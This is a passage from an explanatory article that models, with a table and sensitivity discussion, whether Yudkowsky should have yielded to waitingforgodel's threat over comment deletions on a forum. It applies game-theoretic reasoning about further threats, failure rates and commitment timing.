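- Yielding costs (1 + k) × c + k × f × R.

When the catastrophe is enormous and c is only a nuisance, the comparison depends almost entirely on the terms containing R. Yielding is then worse whenever k × f is greater than s, however large R is. The results below use the vow's 6,790 expected deaths as R and assume that a threatener has an 80% chance of following through after a refusal, and that 10% of later threats go ahead even though the target yields.

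| Further threats that yielding invites | Expected deaths if the target yields | Expected deaths if the target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,358 | 5,432 |
| 8 | 5,432 | 5,432 |
| 20 | 13,580 | 5,432 |

If extinction were a thousand times worse, every loss in the table would be a thousand times larger, but the break-even point would still be eight further threats. High stakes alone are therefore not enough reason for a target to give way, because the stakes are just as high in all the future threats that giving way would encourage.

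The result depends heavily on f. If yielding always prevented the disaster, f would be zero, and the target would suffer only one nuisance per threat. At $10 each, about 7.7 billion threats would make yielding as costly as refusing once, so high stakes would favor yielding. But f is unlikely to be zero, because threateners make mistakes about who deleted what, and two of them may make opposite demands. A threatener who has succeeded once may also keep asking for more until the target refuses.

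The number of further threats, k, is just as uncertain. If nobody else will learn that the target gave way, and the threatener can't come back, k is zero and giving way is better. The forum dispute had a large audience, some of whom enjoyed provoking moderators, so k was probably above zero. Nobody in the thread had evidence about whether it was closer to 2 or to 20.

The table also shows refusing as a single event, but the vow applied to every future deletion. If Yudkowsky expected to delete ten more comments, refusing would have added ten times as much risk, and the break-even point would have been 80 further threats. Refusing may also attract some new threats from people who want to test it.

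Finally, the model assumes that every threat carries the same chance of the same catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because it is the same for every threat, but the probabilities may differ. If later imitators could credibly threaten only a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, it would take 8,000 of them to justify refusing a genuine one-in-a-million threat now. The target therefore has more reason to yield when a threat carries an unusually high chance of catastrophe than when the catastrophe is unusually bad.

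A policy of refusal also has to come early enough for the threatener to know about it. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies players who can bind themselves irrevocably to a plan. A newcomer may be able to deter another player's threat by committing first, but not by committing last, because the threat is already in place. When the quarrel broke out in December, waitingforgodel had made the vow seven weeks earlier and was refusing to reconsider. Ignoring the vow at that point could no longer prevent it, but could still discourage the next person from making a similar threat.

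Waitingforgodel understood the value of committing first, and called the situation "symmetric" because each side was subject to the other's rules. That symmetry makes such contests dangerous, because if both sides want to be the one that can't back down, both may succeed. The threatener then carries out the threat against a target who was never going to obey.

According to waitingforgodel, who called the result an impasse, Yudkowsky did not yield and the emails were to continue. It is unknown whether his refusal discouraged anyone else.

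His decision is easy to defend for someone who thought the emails had almost no effect, because refusing then did almost no harm and even a few imitators would have been a nuisance. It is harder to defend for someone who believed the one-in-a-million figure. Waitingforgodel was apparently certain to follow through, so s is 1. With f at 10%, each act of defiance would have had to prevent more than ten similar threats to justify its 6,790 expected deaths.
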